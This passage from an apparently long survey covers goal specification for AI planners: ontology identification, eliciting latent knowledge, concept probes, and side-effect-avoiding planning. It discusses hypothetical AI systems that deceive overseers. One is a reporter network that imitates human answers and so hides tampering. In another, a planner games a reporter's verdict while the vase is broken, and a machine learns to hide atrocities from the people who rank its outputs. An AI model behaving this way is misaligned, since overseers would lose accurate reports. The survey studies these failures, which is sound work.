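The search uses these estimates to decide where to look first. If they are wrong, it may take longer, return a worse path or find nothing in the time available. But it accepts a path only if the final state passes the goal test, so a bad estimate can't make it accept a path that ends with a broken vase if the goal rules that out.

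The person therefore has to trust the ordinary code, which somebody can read and test. They must also have included the vase in the rules, since the logic does nothing about omissions. The advantage would shrink if a learned world model supplied the states, which a programmer could arrange because DeepXube accepts any Python code as the description of a domain. The goal test would then apply to a predicted state, and a network like the one behind "small" might be needed to determine whether "broken" was true of it.

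Quartey's system, LIMP, lets a person give an instruction in everyday language and check the resulting goal. It uses language and vision models to translate the instruction into explicit constraints and a map of the objects mentioned, which a planner then uses. If the system mistakes another piece of furniture for the sofa, the person can see the mistake on the map before the robot moves, whereas in LAGO it would be somewhere in a list of numbers. The person still has to look at the map and notice what the constraints leave out.

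## Finding a human concept inside a learned model

A list of numbers would be less of an obstacle if someone had a function that could tell from the list whether the vase is whole. The goal specifier could put that function in the goal, much as they would put vase-intact in a classical goal, and the planner could apply it to predicted states. Alignment researchers call the search for such a function ontology identification, where a model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world.

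These researchers usually describe a general problem in which somebody defines a goal using one description of the world, and the agent plans using a different description that nobody designed. *Ontology identification* illustrates this with an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power and whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and the agent's model lists atoms by type, with carbon as type 6. The goal is then to maximize the number of type-6 objects bound to exactly four others of type 6. If the agent later adopts a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, which has no type-6 objects, that number is zero whatever the agent does.

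Restricting the agent to its first model doesn't help. If it can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation of nuclear experiments is that a gigantic computer built of such atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world that contains this computer.

The natural fix is to redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons. Someone must then decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same bonds but has two more neutrons than carbon-12. The programmers never considered this because their model had no neutrons. The agent could ask them, but its definition of a programmer may also refer to carbon atoms, in which case that definition needs the same fix.

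New physics is an extreme case. According to the article, problems should arise much earlier, when a learner merely finds a more efficient way to represent the same things. Retraining alone can cause them, as in Latplan, where the numbered propositions can change meaning between training runs.

### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early proposal for translating goals automatically. The agents' models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state in the old model.

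De Blanc looks for a matrix M that translates each new state s into a probability distribution over old states o. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σₒ M(o, s) U(o)

To find M, he adds a second matrix, R, that translates from old states to new ones, and requires that each model can stand in for the other:

R T₀ˣ M ≈ T₁ˣ and M T₁ˣ R ≈ T₀ˣ

The first condition, read from right to left, translates a state from the new model into the old one, takes action x there, and translates the result back. This should give nearly the same prediction as taking x in the new model. The sensor readings should match too, so A₀M ≈ A₁ and A₁R ≈ A₀. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program then adjusts M and R to make the total divergence as small as it can.

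He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, and its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best of ten runs produced the translation in the second column below. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

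| New place | Old place it translates to | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "second place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, but a goal about the corridor's interior becomes ambiguous because the new middle place resembles two old ones equally.

The translation depends only on what states do, so renumbering them doesn't change it. For the same reason, it can't distinguish two states that do the same things. Suppose a coin lies under a cup where no sensor can detect it, and one action turns it over. Swapping heads and tails doesn't change any transition or sensor reading, so M can translate heads as tails and fit equally well, and an agent whose goal is heads may leave the coin on tails.

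De Blanc doesn't discuss old concepts that have no counterpart in the new model, but his formula determines what happens to them. Each column of M adds up to 1, so M always returns a mixture of old states and can't return "none of these". Suppose the old model contains a ghost that comes when the agent rings a bell. If M never translated anything as the ghost, the translated model would give probability zero to something the old model predicts with certainty, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite. M therefore has to translate some real state, perhaps a draughty room, as the ghost with at least a small probability. If that makes a draughty room worth 0.01 and other rooms worth 0, an agent that cares only about the ghost will open the windows to make its room draughty.

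The ghost can drop out of M only if no action in the old model leads to the ghost's state. In that case every new state is worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Either way, nobody gets a warning that the goal no longer refers to anything.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't tractable for large models. At best, it would help someone carry over goals from a small model they understand to a learned one with the same actions and sensors and nearly the same structure. Those goals would have to be about states that behave differently from one another. They couldn't rely on the method to protect anything that only the new model represents. If the old model had no vase, M may translate an intact vase and a broken one into the same old state, which gives them the same utility.

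### The pointers problem

The ghost example comes from *The Pointers Problem* (2020), in which John Wentworth describes the same mismatch between a person and a machine. People mostly want things that depend on latent variables, which are things in their model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. For example, someone can want a person who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out. They want it to be true, not just to believe it. But "living happily" is a variable in their model, and such variables may have no counterpart in the machine's model, or even in the world.

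Wentworth asks whether the latent variables in a person's model correspond to any functions of variables in the world or in another model, and if so, which functions and which variables. Part of the question is how to define "correspond" precisely enough for a machine to aim at that correspondence.

He shows how two simple ways of avoiding the question fail. In the first, a machine shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include mass graves, but most pictures of a world with a hidden genocide show nothing of it, so the machine learns to hide mass killings. In the second, the machine describes its possible actions and the person ranks those. The person then has to predict each action's effects, and may lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a premodern thinker would have lacked the concepts to understand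 genetic engineering.

Any planner that works on a person's behalf therefore faces a dilemma. Its predictions may be wrong if it uses the person's model, but if it uses a better model of its own, the variables in the person's goal may be undefined.

This is a warning for anyone specifying a goal, but it doesn't provide a method. Photographs and rankings convey how things look to the person, so a convincing replica satisfies a goal picture of an intact vase as well as the real vase does. And if a search of the model for some concept fails, that may be because the concept refers to nothing real, in which case more searching is useless. Wentworth doesn't think every concept has this problem. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. That pattern is useful to any good predictor, however foreign the rest of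 its model is.

### A truthful reporter and an imitator

Even when a model contains the fact a person cares about, extracting it can be hard. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a machine that guards a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor takes the camera's view and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The machine carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. In some of these videos, the diamond appears safe only because somebody has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. Predicting such a video correctly presumably requires information about the swap or tampering, so the predictor's latent state should contain it.

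Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a network that reads the latent state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer. At least two reporters would answer those cases correctly. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's internal variables into human concepts and answers truthfully. The other, the human simulator, gives the answer a person would give after watching the predicted video.

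| What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trapdoor stops the robber | Diamond there | Diamond there | Diamond there |
| The robber walks out with the diamond in plain view | Diamond gone | Diamond gone | Diamond gone |
| The robber leaves a fake that nobody can detect | Diamond gone | Diamond there | Diamond there, if anybody labels the case |

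If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters answer everything correctly and have the same training loss, so the loss alone cannot determine which one training produces. Adding the third case favors the simulator, because people label that case wrongly and the simulator reproduces their mistake.

#### Better data and extra penalties

Better labels only partly solve the problem. Suppose the person who operates the vault tries to fool other people and then labels the video themselves. An ordinary human simulator would miss the trick and be penalized in training. A reporter that searched for every trick a human could devise would label the video correctly, but it would still miss a theft that relied on physics no human knows. Machine assistants could teach people more physics, but a theft could still rely on physics they hadn't learned. In the extreme case, people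 might adopt whatever model predicts best. If that model had no variable for diamonds, they could use it to label only the video, and they would face the problem of ontology identification again.

Christiano and colleagues also try adding penalties that favour the translator. A penalty on complexity might eliminate the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but translating from an enormous predictor could be more complex still. They find a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. This penalty fails if the inferences a human would make take little computation.

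Another penalty applies to reporters that wait for the finished video, because a truthful reporter could answer as soon as the predictor has computed whether there is a theft. This penalty can fail if a robber tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal. A bad reporter could then predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, and answer "yes" before the predictor has computed what the truthful reporter needs.

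#### How much the counterexamples prove

All of these counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe any possible network on which it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable the systems become. They don't claim that training usually produces human simulators, and they say it is plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones truthfully. Their argument shows that good answers on cases people can check are not enough to establish that it would. The Alignment Research Center's later post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, pursues the narrower goal of distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to.

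The gap matters more when a planner optimizes against the reporter than when the reporter only answers questions. If a goal specifier writes "the reporter answers that the vase is whole" into the goal, the planner searches for states in which the reporter gives that answer. Any easy plan that produces the answer then scores well, even if the vase is broken. No reporter can recover information missing from the latent state, and the original LeWM's latent state probably lacked object positions.

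### The case that good models contain human concepts

Translation would be much easier if most good predictors used roughly the concepts that people use, as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis proposes. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he first claims that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. A gear consists of a vast number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle of rotation. He also claims that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that many different kinds of learner will arrive at approximately the same ones.

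Each claim suggests an experiment. Researchers could simulate a system in detail, measure how much information reaches its distant parts, and check whether people recognize the summaries of that information. They could also train various learners in a simulated world whose abstractions are known, and look for those abstractions inside them. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that such evidence may show only that an abstraction is useful. Competing scientific schools can each have useful concepts for the same phenomenon. Someone specifying a goal needs the machine's concept to be the same as theirs, or at least needs their concept to be among those the machine has learned.

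#### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove part of the hypothesis in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about observations X₁ and X₂ but may explain them by different latent variables. They ask when one agent's concept must be a function of the other's latent variable Λ, whatever Λ is.

Suppose a concept c can be computed from either observation alone, so that c = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Suppose also that Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given Λ. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So c is constant given Λ, which means it is a function of Λ.

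Let X₁ and X₂ be photographs of a vase from opposite sides. Both show whether the vase is in pieces, so any latent state that explains what the photographs share must determine whether it is. The latent state need not record a hairline crack that shows only in X₁. For example, a model could use X₂ itself as its latent state, which satisfies the condition on Λ but doesn't record the crack. Wentworth and Lorell use this argument to prove that the guarantee covers only what shows in both X₁ and X₂. They also show that their results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

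The theorem and the diamond problem are therefore compatible. A perfect fake looks right from every camera, so nobody can tell from any single view whether the diamond is real, and the theorem doesn't apply to that concept. If the model predicts well, the theorem guarantees that a function exists for concepts that leave the same trace in several places, but it doesn't provide the function or guarantee that the function is simple.

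### Concepts in trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is already the usual outcome. They point out that infants learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks contain a lot of structure that people can interpret, and that engineers have successfully merged parts of different networks. This is decent evidence for shared concepts at the scale of everyday life. It's weaker evidence about learners in general, because most large networks train on text and photographs that people made.

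Concepts in networks often behave roughly like directions in the latent space. Someone can test for a concept by checking whether w · z > b, where z is the latent state, w is a list of weights and b is a cut-off, with w and b fitted to labelled examples. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies how such directions form. In the ideal case, which the paper calls perfect abstraction, a test fitted in some circumstances also works in others. Simple theories predict that training ends in perfect abstraction, but real networks seldom reach it and can move away from it during training. A goal specifier who fits a test for broken vases in kitchens should therefore check it again in workshops, and after any further training.

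It may also be unclear where in the network to look. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) follows six concepts through the layers of 22 language models, and also reports results from a separate validation paper by Henry, which covers 17 concepts and 45 models. Emotional and epistemic concepts tended to form over a wider range of layers than grammatical ones. In the larger test, the correlation between a concept's abstractness and the width of this range was only 0.307 and relied on the author's own ranking of abstractness, so it is at most weak evidence that more abstract concepts form over more layers.

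Another weakness of a fitted test is that the concept may come from the labels and play no part in the network's computation. *Asking without Telling* (2020) avoids this by letting categories emerge from a language model's codes without supplying the human ones. The resulting categories showed that the models ELMo and BERT separated out people and dates respectively, and that both distinguished small numbers from large. A match between an emergent category and a human concept is good evidence that the concept is present, but failure to find a match is little evidence that it is absent, since the method can miss structure.

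*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a stricter standard, matching an algorithm to a network's causal structure. The network had learned to judge whether two pairs stand in the same relation. A simple algorithm written by people matched its causal structure, but only after researchers translated the network's internal variables, whose original layout looked nothing like the algorithm. For a planner, such a match would be more reassuring than a successful test, because it connects the concept to what the model predicts next. However, the task was tiny, and the researchers already knew which algorithm they were looking for.

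*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), which generates thousands of grid puzzles around 16 human concepts, reports the least favourable result for shared concepts. The best reasoning model solved all ten test grids on fewer than 24% of the tasks. That standard is severe, because a model that solved each grid independently 86% of the time would meet it on only 22% of tasks. The more relevant finding here is that tasks involving the movement of objects often clustered together even when they belonged to different human concepts and followed quite different rules. The clustering reflected some useful abstraction, but one that grouped the puzzles differently from the human concepts.

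The original LeWM's failure to represent objects doesn't count against the hypothesis, which concerns good predictors, because LeWM also predicted badly.

None of these experiments shows which kind of reporter the training produces, because they use concepts that people can check from the input. A goal specifier can test this for one concept at a time. They could damage the vase in a way that a person who watched the video and knew the robot's movements would miss, then inspect the vase by hand. If the function outputs "whole", it is either predicting a viewer's answer or reading a latent state that lacks the damage. If it outputs "broken", it has passed a test that the simplest human simulator would fail. It might still be predicting what a very well-informed human would conclude, which is good enough for a robot driving to a desk, but not for a planner whose plans no human can follow.

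## Avoiding changes that the goal does not mention

A function that detects broken vases protects the vase only if somebody thinks to include that function in the goal. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues try to protect things the person never thought of. Their planner receives the same incomplete goal, but among the plans that achieve it, the planner looks for one that leaves the rest of the world unchanged, or at least leaves it as useful to others as it was.

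A person can't make an ordinary planner avoid these changes by adding every initially true fluent to the goal. In the desk errand, the goal would become {at-desk, at-start, vase-intact}, which requires the robot to be in two places at once. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) points out that in larger tasks nobody can tell beforehand which facts a plan can preserve, so the planner has to treat each fact as something to preserve if it can.

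### Counting changed fluents

A fluent side effect is a change in a fluent's truth value between the initial and final states that isn't part of the goal. The side effect is f if f changes from false to true, and "not f" if f changes from true to false. A fluent-preserving plan reaches the goal with as few fluent side effects as possible.

With the goal {at-desk}, the three-fluent model gives these counts:

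| Plan | at-start | vase-intact | Fluent side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | true → false | true → false | 2 |
| Detour | true → false | stays true | 1 |

The fluent at-desk also changes, but the goal requires that change. The detour has the lower count, so the planner chooses it and the vase stays intact, even though the goal does not mention the vase.

Under this definition, only the first and last states matter. A robot may open a door on its way as long as it closes the door again, so the definition encourages tidying up. It also doesn't count temporary harm. A robot that blocks a fire exit for an hour and then moves away has no side effect on the exit.

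Amodei and colleagues described a general version of this idea in 2016 as "very naive". They objected that a machine trying to keep the world close to its initial state will also resist changes that other people or natural processes make. Klassen and colleagues reply that classical planning assumes nothing changes except through the planner's own actions, so the problem hardly arises there. In a real house, though, somebody might take a cup to the kitchen while the robot is working. If the robot then replans but still compares everything with the original state, it could lower its count of changes by bringing the cup back.

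### The compilation, step by step

Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into another planning problem, in which actions have costs, and give the result to an existing planner that looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. Planning researchers call such a translation a compilation. This one adapts a 2009 method by Keyder and Geffner for soft goals, which a planner should reach if it can but may skip for a penalty.

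1. Each original action keeps its preconditions and effects and costs nothing. It gets one extra precondition, that a new fluent called ended is false.
2. A new action, end, requires the original goal to be true and makes ended true. No original action is possible after that, so the state of the world can no longer change.
3. For each fluent f outside the goal, the compilation adds two actions, ✓f and ×f. The check action ✓f requires f to have its initial value, and the cross action ×f requires f to have the opposite value. Both require ended, and both make a new fluent, noted-f, true.
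4. Each cross action costs 1, and every other action is free.
5. The new goal is ended together with noted-f for every f outside the original goal.

The planner must therefore record a check or a cross for every fluent that the goal left open. It can't choose the free check for a fluent that has changed, because the check's precondition is false. In the desk errand, the two plans become:

| Route | Actions in the compiled problem | Cost |
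|---|---|---|
| Direct | drive-direct, end, ×at-start, ×vase-intact | 2 |
| Detour | leave-by-side, reach-desk-from-side, end, ×at-start, ✓vase-intact | 1 |

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove that the cost of the compiled plan matches the number of fluent side effects. The lowest-cost compiled plan is therefore a fluent-preserving plan followed by some bookkeeping actions.

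The bookkeeping can slow the search because the planner could record the fluents in any order, and ten fluents allow 3,628,800 orders. Klassen and colleagues avoid this by fixing one arbitrary order in advance.

### Putting a price on each change

Since the original actions cost nothing, this planner would take a thousand extra steps to avoid changing one fluent. Pozanco and colleagues count changes in nearly the same way but add the cost of the actions. Their measure, plan disruption, is the number of fluents that differ between the initial and final states. It includes the changes the goal requires, but every successful plan makes those, so they don't affect which plan has the lowest count.

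In their "lazy" compilation, the planner again checks the fluents after reaching the goal, and adds ω to the plan's ordinary cost for each one that has changed. If every action in the desk errand has a cost of 1, the direct route has a total cost of 1 + 3ω and the detour 2 + 2ω. The detour has the lower cost only if ω is greater than 1, so somebody has to decide how many extra actions an unchanged fluent is worth.

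Pozanco and colleagues also offer an "eager" compilation, which charges for changes as they happen and so gives the search earlier guidance. An action a with ordinary cost c(a) now costs

c(a) + ω · |(Add(a) \ I) ∪ (Del(a) ∩ I)|

where I is the initial state. The planner pays whenever an action adds a fluent that was false at the start or deletes one that was true. Pozanco and colleagues acknowledge that this can overstate the disruption of a plan.

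The formula also removes the reason to undo changes. Suppose the robot opens a door that was closed at the start. Opening it adds an extra ω to the plan's cost. Closing it again adds the cost of another action without removing ω, so the lowest-cost plan leaves the door open. With the lazy compilation, closing the door lowers the total cost whenever ω is greater than the cost of the closing action. The eager version may be easier to solve, but it loses this useful incentive to undo side effects. Pozanco and colleagues report that planners can solve the reformulated problems in practice and find plans that balance cost and disruption.

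### The same room in a richer vocabulary

A learned model may describe the room in more detail. Suppose it has two more fluents, door-closed and light-on. The detour leads through a side room. The door to that room opens automatically and stays open, and a sensor turns on the light. The robot has no action that closes the door or turns off the light.

| Fluent outside the goal | At the start | After the direct route | After the detour |
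|---|---|---|---|
| at-start | true | false | false |
| vase-intact | true | false | true |
| door-closed | true | true | false |
| light-on | false | false | true |
| Fluent side effects | | 2 | 3 |

The fluent-preserving plan is now the direct route, and the robot breaks the vase, so a more complete model has led to a worse plan. The room is the same. When the model had three fluents, the door also opened and the light also came on, but the model didn't record these changes.

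More detail could just as easily reverse the result. If the vocabulary also included vase-upright and vase-on-stand, and the collision made both false, the direct route would have four side effects and the detour would have three. The planner's choice depends on how many fluents the vocabulary happens to include for each object.

Even in ordinary planning models, the number of changes counted depends on how the model describes the world. In a delivery example by Pozanco and colleagues, a truck starts in town C and may finish there or in town A. Finishing in A adds two to the disruption, because at(truck, C) becomes false and at(truck, A) becomes true. A different model might store the truck's location as a binary number. Moving from location 3 to location 4 would then change all three bits, from 011 to 100, while moving from 3 to 2 would change only one. When a program such as Ajith and Chamzas's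 creates the bits, a low count may not correspond to a change that a person would call small. In that system and in Latplan, the goal picture also fixes every bit, so all successful plans end in the same state and have the same count.

Klassen and colleagues suggest giving some fluents more weight than others. In the five-fluent model, if a broken vase has weight w, the direct route scores 1 + w and the detour scores 3, so the vase is safe when w is greater than 2. But someone has to know that vases matter and find the fluent that represents them, and a goal specifier who could do that could have put vase-intact in the goal. Weights still have one advantage over a longer goal, because an expert could set them once and everyone who later used the model would benefit.

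### What other agents can still do

Counting changes gives an open door the same weight as a broken vase, although only the door can be returned to its earlier state. In reinforcement learning, Krakovna and colleagues had already tried to use this difference in 2019, when they proposed penalizing a machine for making states harder to reach. Under this penalty, breaking a vase is worse than leaving a door open, because the machine can still close the door but can't reach any state in which the vase is whole.

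Reachability penalties take a lot of computation. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that the work required by the straightforward method grows quadratically with the number of states. A model with 10 fluents has about a million pairs of states, and one with 35 has more than 10²¹. A simpler rule requires only that the machine can return to the initial state, but irreversible changes often make that impossible.

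These penalties also concern only what the machine itself can do. As Klassen and colleagues point out, a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter agents can't. They therefore consider several agents, each with its own actions. The robot carries out its plan, and then one of the agents acts in the environment as the robot left it.

#### Goal and policy side effects

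A goal is achievable for an agent if some sequence of that agent's own actions reaches it. A plan has a goal side effect if an agent could have achieved a goal before the plan but can't afterwards. The planner receives a list H of possible goals, each paired with an agent and a weight. Every goal on the list must be achievable at the start. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals it blocks, and a goal-preserving plan is one with the lowest score.

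Suppose H contains one entry, in which a person wants to put flowers in the vase. The direct route blocks this goal and scores 1, while the detour scores 0. The open door and the light don't stop the person from putting flowers in the vase, so they don't affect the score. Adding fluents for them therefore no longer leads the robot to break the vase.

The weights can be the probabilities of the next agent and its goal, in which case a goal-preserving plan minimizes the chance of blocking that agent. They can also represent how important it is to leave each option open, whether or not anyone will use it.

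An agent's habits can be described by a partial policy, which is a rule that gives an action for some states. A plan has a policy side effect if following a given policy would have reached a goal before the plan but won't after it. Suppose the robot moves the vase, unbroken, from its shelf to a cupboard. The person can still fill it, but their usual routine of taking it from the shelf fails. A policy-preserving plan minimizes the total weight of these side effects. Any plan that blocks a goal also spoils every policy that used to reach it, but a plan can spoil a policy and still leave the agent another way to reach the goal.

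#### The other two compilations

For policies, the compilation starts from a plan that the other agent might follow and works backwards from its goal. This is called regression. The condition φ must hold after action a if and only if

(φ \ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a)

holds before it, provided that a doesn't delete anything in φ and the agent carries it out. Say the person takes the vase from the shelf and then fills it. Filling requires holding-vase and vase-intact and adds vase-filled. Taking requires vase-on-shelf, deletes it and adds holding-vase. Regression gives three conditions:

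- {vase-filled}, if the goal is already true
- {holding-vase, vase-intact}, if only the filling remains
- {vase-on-shelf, vase-intact}, if both actions remain

After the robot finishes, the planner may use a zero-cost check action if any of these conditions holds. Otherwise it must use a cross action, whose cost is the policy's weight.

The compilation for goals has to determine whether each of the other agents has a plan that would reach its goal. When the robot reaches its own goal, a clone action saves a copy of the state. The other agents then attempt their goals in turn, and the compiled plan restores the saved state before each attempt. A successful attempt adds no penalty, while giving up adds a penalty equal to the goal's weight. The planner therefore searches for the robot's plan and the other agents' plans at the same time.

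### What the experiments found

Klassen and colleagues tested all three methods on a small domain they created, called Canadian wildlife, and on versions of three domains from planning competitions. In the wildlife domain, a robot truck has to reach a factory on a grid. The truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. The truck can clean at most three cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain.

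The standard plan changed 17 fluents that the goal didn't mention and blocked all three animal goals. The fluent-preserving plan changed only 13 but still blocked all three. Having fewer oily cells doesn't help an animal if the remaining ones lie across its path, and counting fluents doesn't favor cleaning those cells over others. The goal-preserving plan blocked only one goal. In Klassen and colleagues' illustrated example, the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but has to take a different route from the one it had planned.

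The competition domains involve aircraft carrying passengers, robots painting floor tiles and hoists moving crates. Klassen and colleagues turned the aircraft, robots and hoists into separate agents. Together with the wildlife problem, this gave ten distinct problems, whose results add up as follows:

| Total over ten problems | Standard planning | Fluent-preserving | Method designed for this measure |
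|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fluents outside the goal | 77 | 50 | 50 |
| Policies that no longer work, of 52 | 40 | 33 | 11 |
| Goals blocked, of 27 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Minimizing changed fluents did little to help the other agents, and in one painting problem it harmed one. The fluent-preserving plan changed two fluents, compared with six for the standard plan, but it blocked another agent's goal that the standard plan had left achievable. The evidence about goals is limited because standard planning blocked any goals in only three of the ten problems. Klassen and colleagues also chose the domains because agents in them can easily interfere with each other, and they caution that the numbers depend heavily on such details.

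Standard planning took about half a second on every problem. On the ten distinct problems, fluent-preserving planning took between 6.2 and 20.2 seconds, policy-preserving planning between 4.9 and 10.4, and goal-preserving planning between 14.1 and 97.2. These times don't include the compilation, which took up to 18.2 seconds.

Extra objects made things much worse. Klassen and colleagues took one crate-moving problem and added one or two copies of every object except the hoists. The copies were irrelevant to the task, and standard planning still took 0.4 seconds.

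| Planning time in seconds | Original problem | One copy of each object | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent-preserving | 7.0 | 44.0 | 163.5 |
| Policy-preserving | 5.7 | 48.8 | 159.3 |
| Goal-preserving | 16.2 | 21.0 | 53.7 |

Tripling the number of these objects made fluent-preserving planning 23 times slower. This is discouraging for planners with large learned vocabularies, because most of a large vocabulary will be irrelevant to any one task. Part of the slowdown comes from a simple implementation that fills every slot of every predicate and action before compiling. Klassen and colleagues think compiling the predicates directly, or filling the slots more selectively, might help.

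People had written all of these domains by hand.

### Where the list of goals comes from

Klassen and colleagues also wrote the possible goals in H by hand. A person who forgets the vase when stating a goal may also forget it when listing what others might want, but a household needs only one list for many errands, and several people can add to it over time. In their position paper, Klassen and colleagues suggest that a program could learn such goals from data. The initial state is another source of information. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* describes a method by Shah and colleagues that relies on the observation that if vases are standing in a room, people must have taken care not to knock them over.

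Klassen and colleagues mention that H could include all possible goals, so that nobody has to choose which ones to include. But any set of fluents can be a goal, so 35 fluents give 2³⁵ possible goals, or about 34 billion. Weighting them equally would also make the planner's choice depend on the vocabulary again. Suppose the detour crushes two dead leaves, and the vocabulary has a fluent for each leaf being whole. The vase and the leaves together allow eight possible goals, counting the empty one. The direct route blocks the four that include the vase, while the detour blocks the six that include at least one leaf, so the planner takes the direct route and breaks the vase.

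A short list has the opposite weakness: the planner ignores harm to any goal that isn't on it. If H includes only the flowers and the detour crosses wet concrete, the detour still scores 0 and the robot leaves tracks in the floor. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that a robot protecting some goals could disrupt the environment further and block others. A fluent-preserving planner would at least count the tracks. Both methods express harm as a penalty, so a planner could add a small penalty for each changed fluent to the one for blocked goals, though its size would again depend on the vocabulary. Klassen and colleagues also warn that somebody could use the same techniques to restrict what others can do.

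The planner tests each goal separately from the same saved state, so it misses conflicts between goals. Suppose two roommates each want an egg, and the robot cooks with all the eggs but one. Either roommate can still have an egg, so the plan blocks neither goal, but they can't both have one. Klassen and colleagues call their treatment "somewhat myopic" for this kind of reason. It doesn't consider sequences of later goals or agents who act at the same time as the robot.

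### What the model has to get right

None of the three methods can protect a vase if the model has no fluent for the vase's condition, as Klassen and colleagues admit. Saisubramanian and colleagues maintain that every model of a complex setting is incomplete.

Goal-preserving planning also needs an accurate model of what other people can do. Suppose a program watches somebody mend a mug and concludes that glue restores any broken object. The planner will then assume that breaking a vase blocks none of a person's goals, since the person could glue it. A model can also be too cautious. The safe learner SAM rules out an action until it has seen enough successful examples. If it has never seen anyone arrange flowers, its model contains no way for the person to fill the vase. That goal then isn't achievable at the start, so it can't be on the list of goals to protect.

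A person who knows what to protect can write the forbidden condition as a formula that must stay false throughout the plan, which also rules out harm on the way to the goal. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) describe a planner for such formulas that learns during its search which states lead inevitably to the forbidden condition.

### Rewards that include other people

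Some of the same researchers extended the concern for other agents to reinforcement learning, where outcomes can be better or worse, not only possible or impossible. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) reward a machine partly for how well others can expect to do afterwards. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the method with a simple example.

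The machine, Alice and Bob are each heading for an exit, and each loses 1 per step. Alice also loses 20 if someone walks on her flowers. "Caring coefficients" determine how much weight the machine gives each person's losses. If Alice's coefficient is 0, the machine walks through her garden. If it is 1, the machine walks around the garden. If it is 10, the machine also builds a fence, at a loss of 50, because Bob's trampling the flowers would otherwise count as a loss of 10 × 20 = 200.

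The machine's fence protects Alice but makes Bob take a longer path. The designer can discourage such interventions by counting each person's prospects after the machine has finished only up to their initial level. The machine then gets no credit for leaving anyone better off than they were at the start.

The machine receives this extra term only when it finishes, so if the term is a large penalty, the best policy may be never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that under some conditions the best policy does finish.

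The method requires information about what other people value, just as goal-preserving planning requires the list H. It represents this information as a set of possible value functions, with a probability for each. A value function gives the total reward a person can expect from any state. Designers can average over the possible functions or protect people against the worst one.

### Changes in what people believe

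A robot can cause trouble by changing what people know, even if it damages nothing. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in somebody's knowledge or beliefs that the objective doesn't mention. If a robot moves the dishes while nobody is watching, a person's true belief about where they are becomes false. If the person knows that the robot moved them but not where to, they become ignorant of the location rather than mistaken about it. A new true belief can also lead to harm, as when an assistant correctly tells someone that a shopping centre is open and they go there and catch an infection.

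Most planning models have no fluents for beliefs, so counting changed fluents misses these effects. The 2023 paper instead extends the considerate reward. When the robot finishes, it receives a share of the reward the person can expect, given the real state and what the person has observed. The observations matter because people act on what they have seen.

Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with a cooking robot and a person who can't see into closed cupboards and doesn't watch the robot. They compared this robot with one that ignores the person and one that assumes the person sees everything. The table shows how much reward the person lost because of the robot's actions.

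| Situation | New method | Ignores the person | Assumes the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
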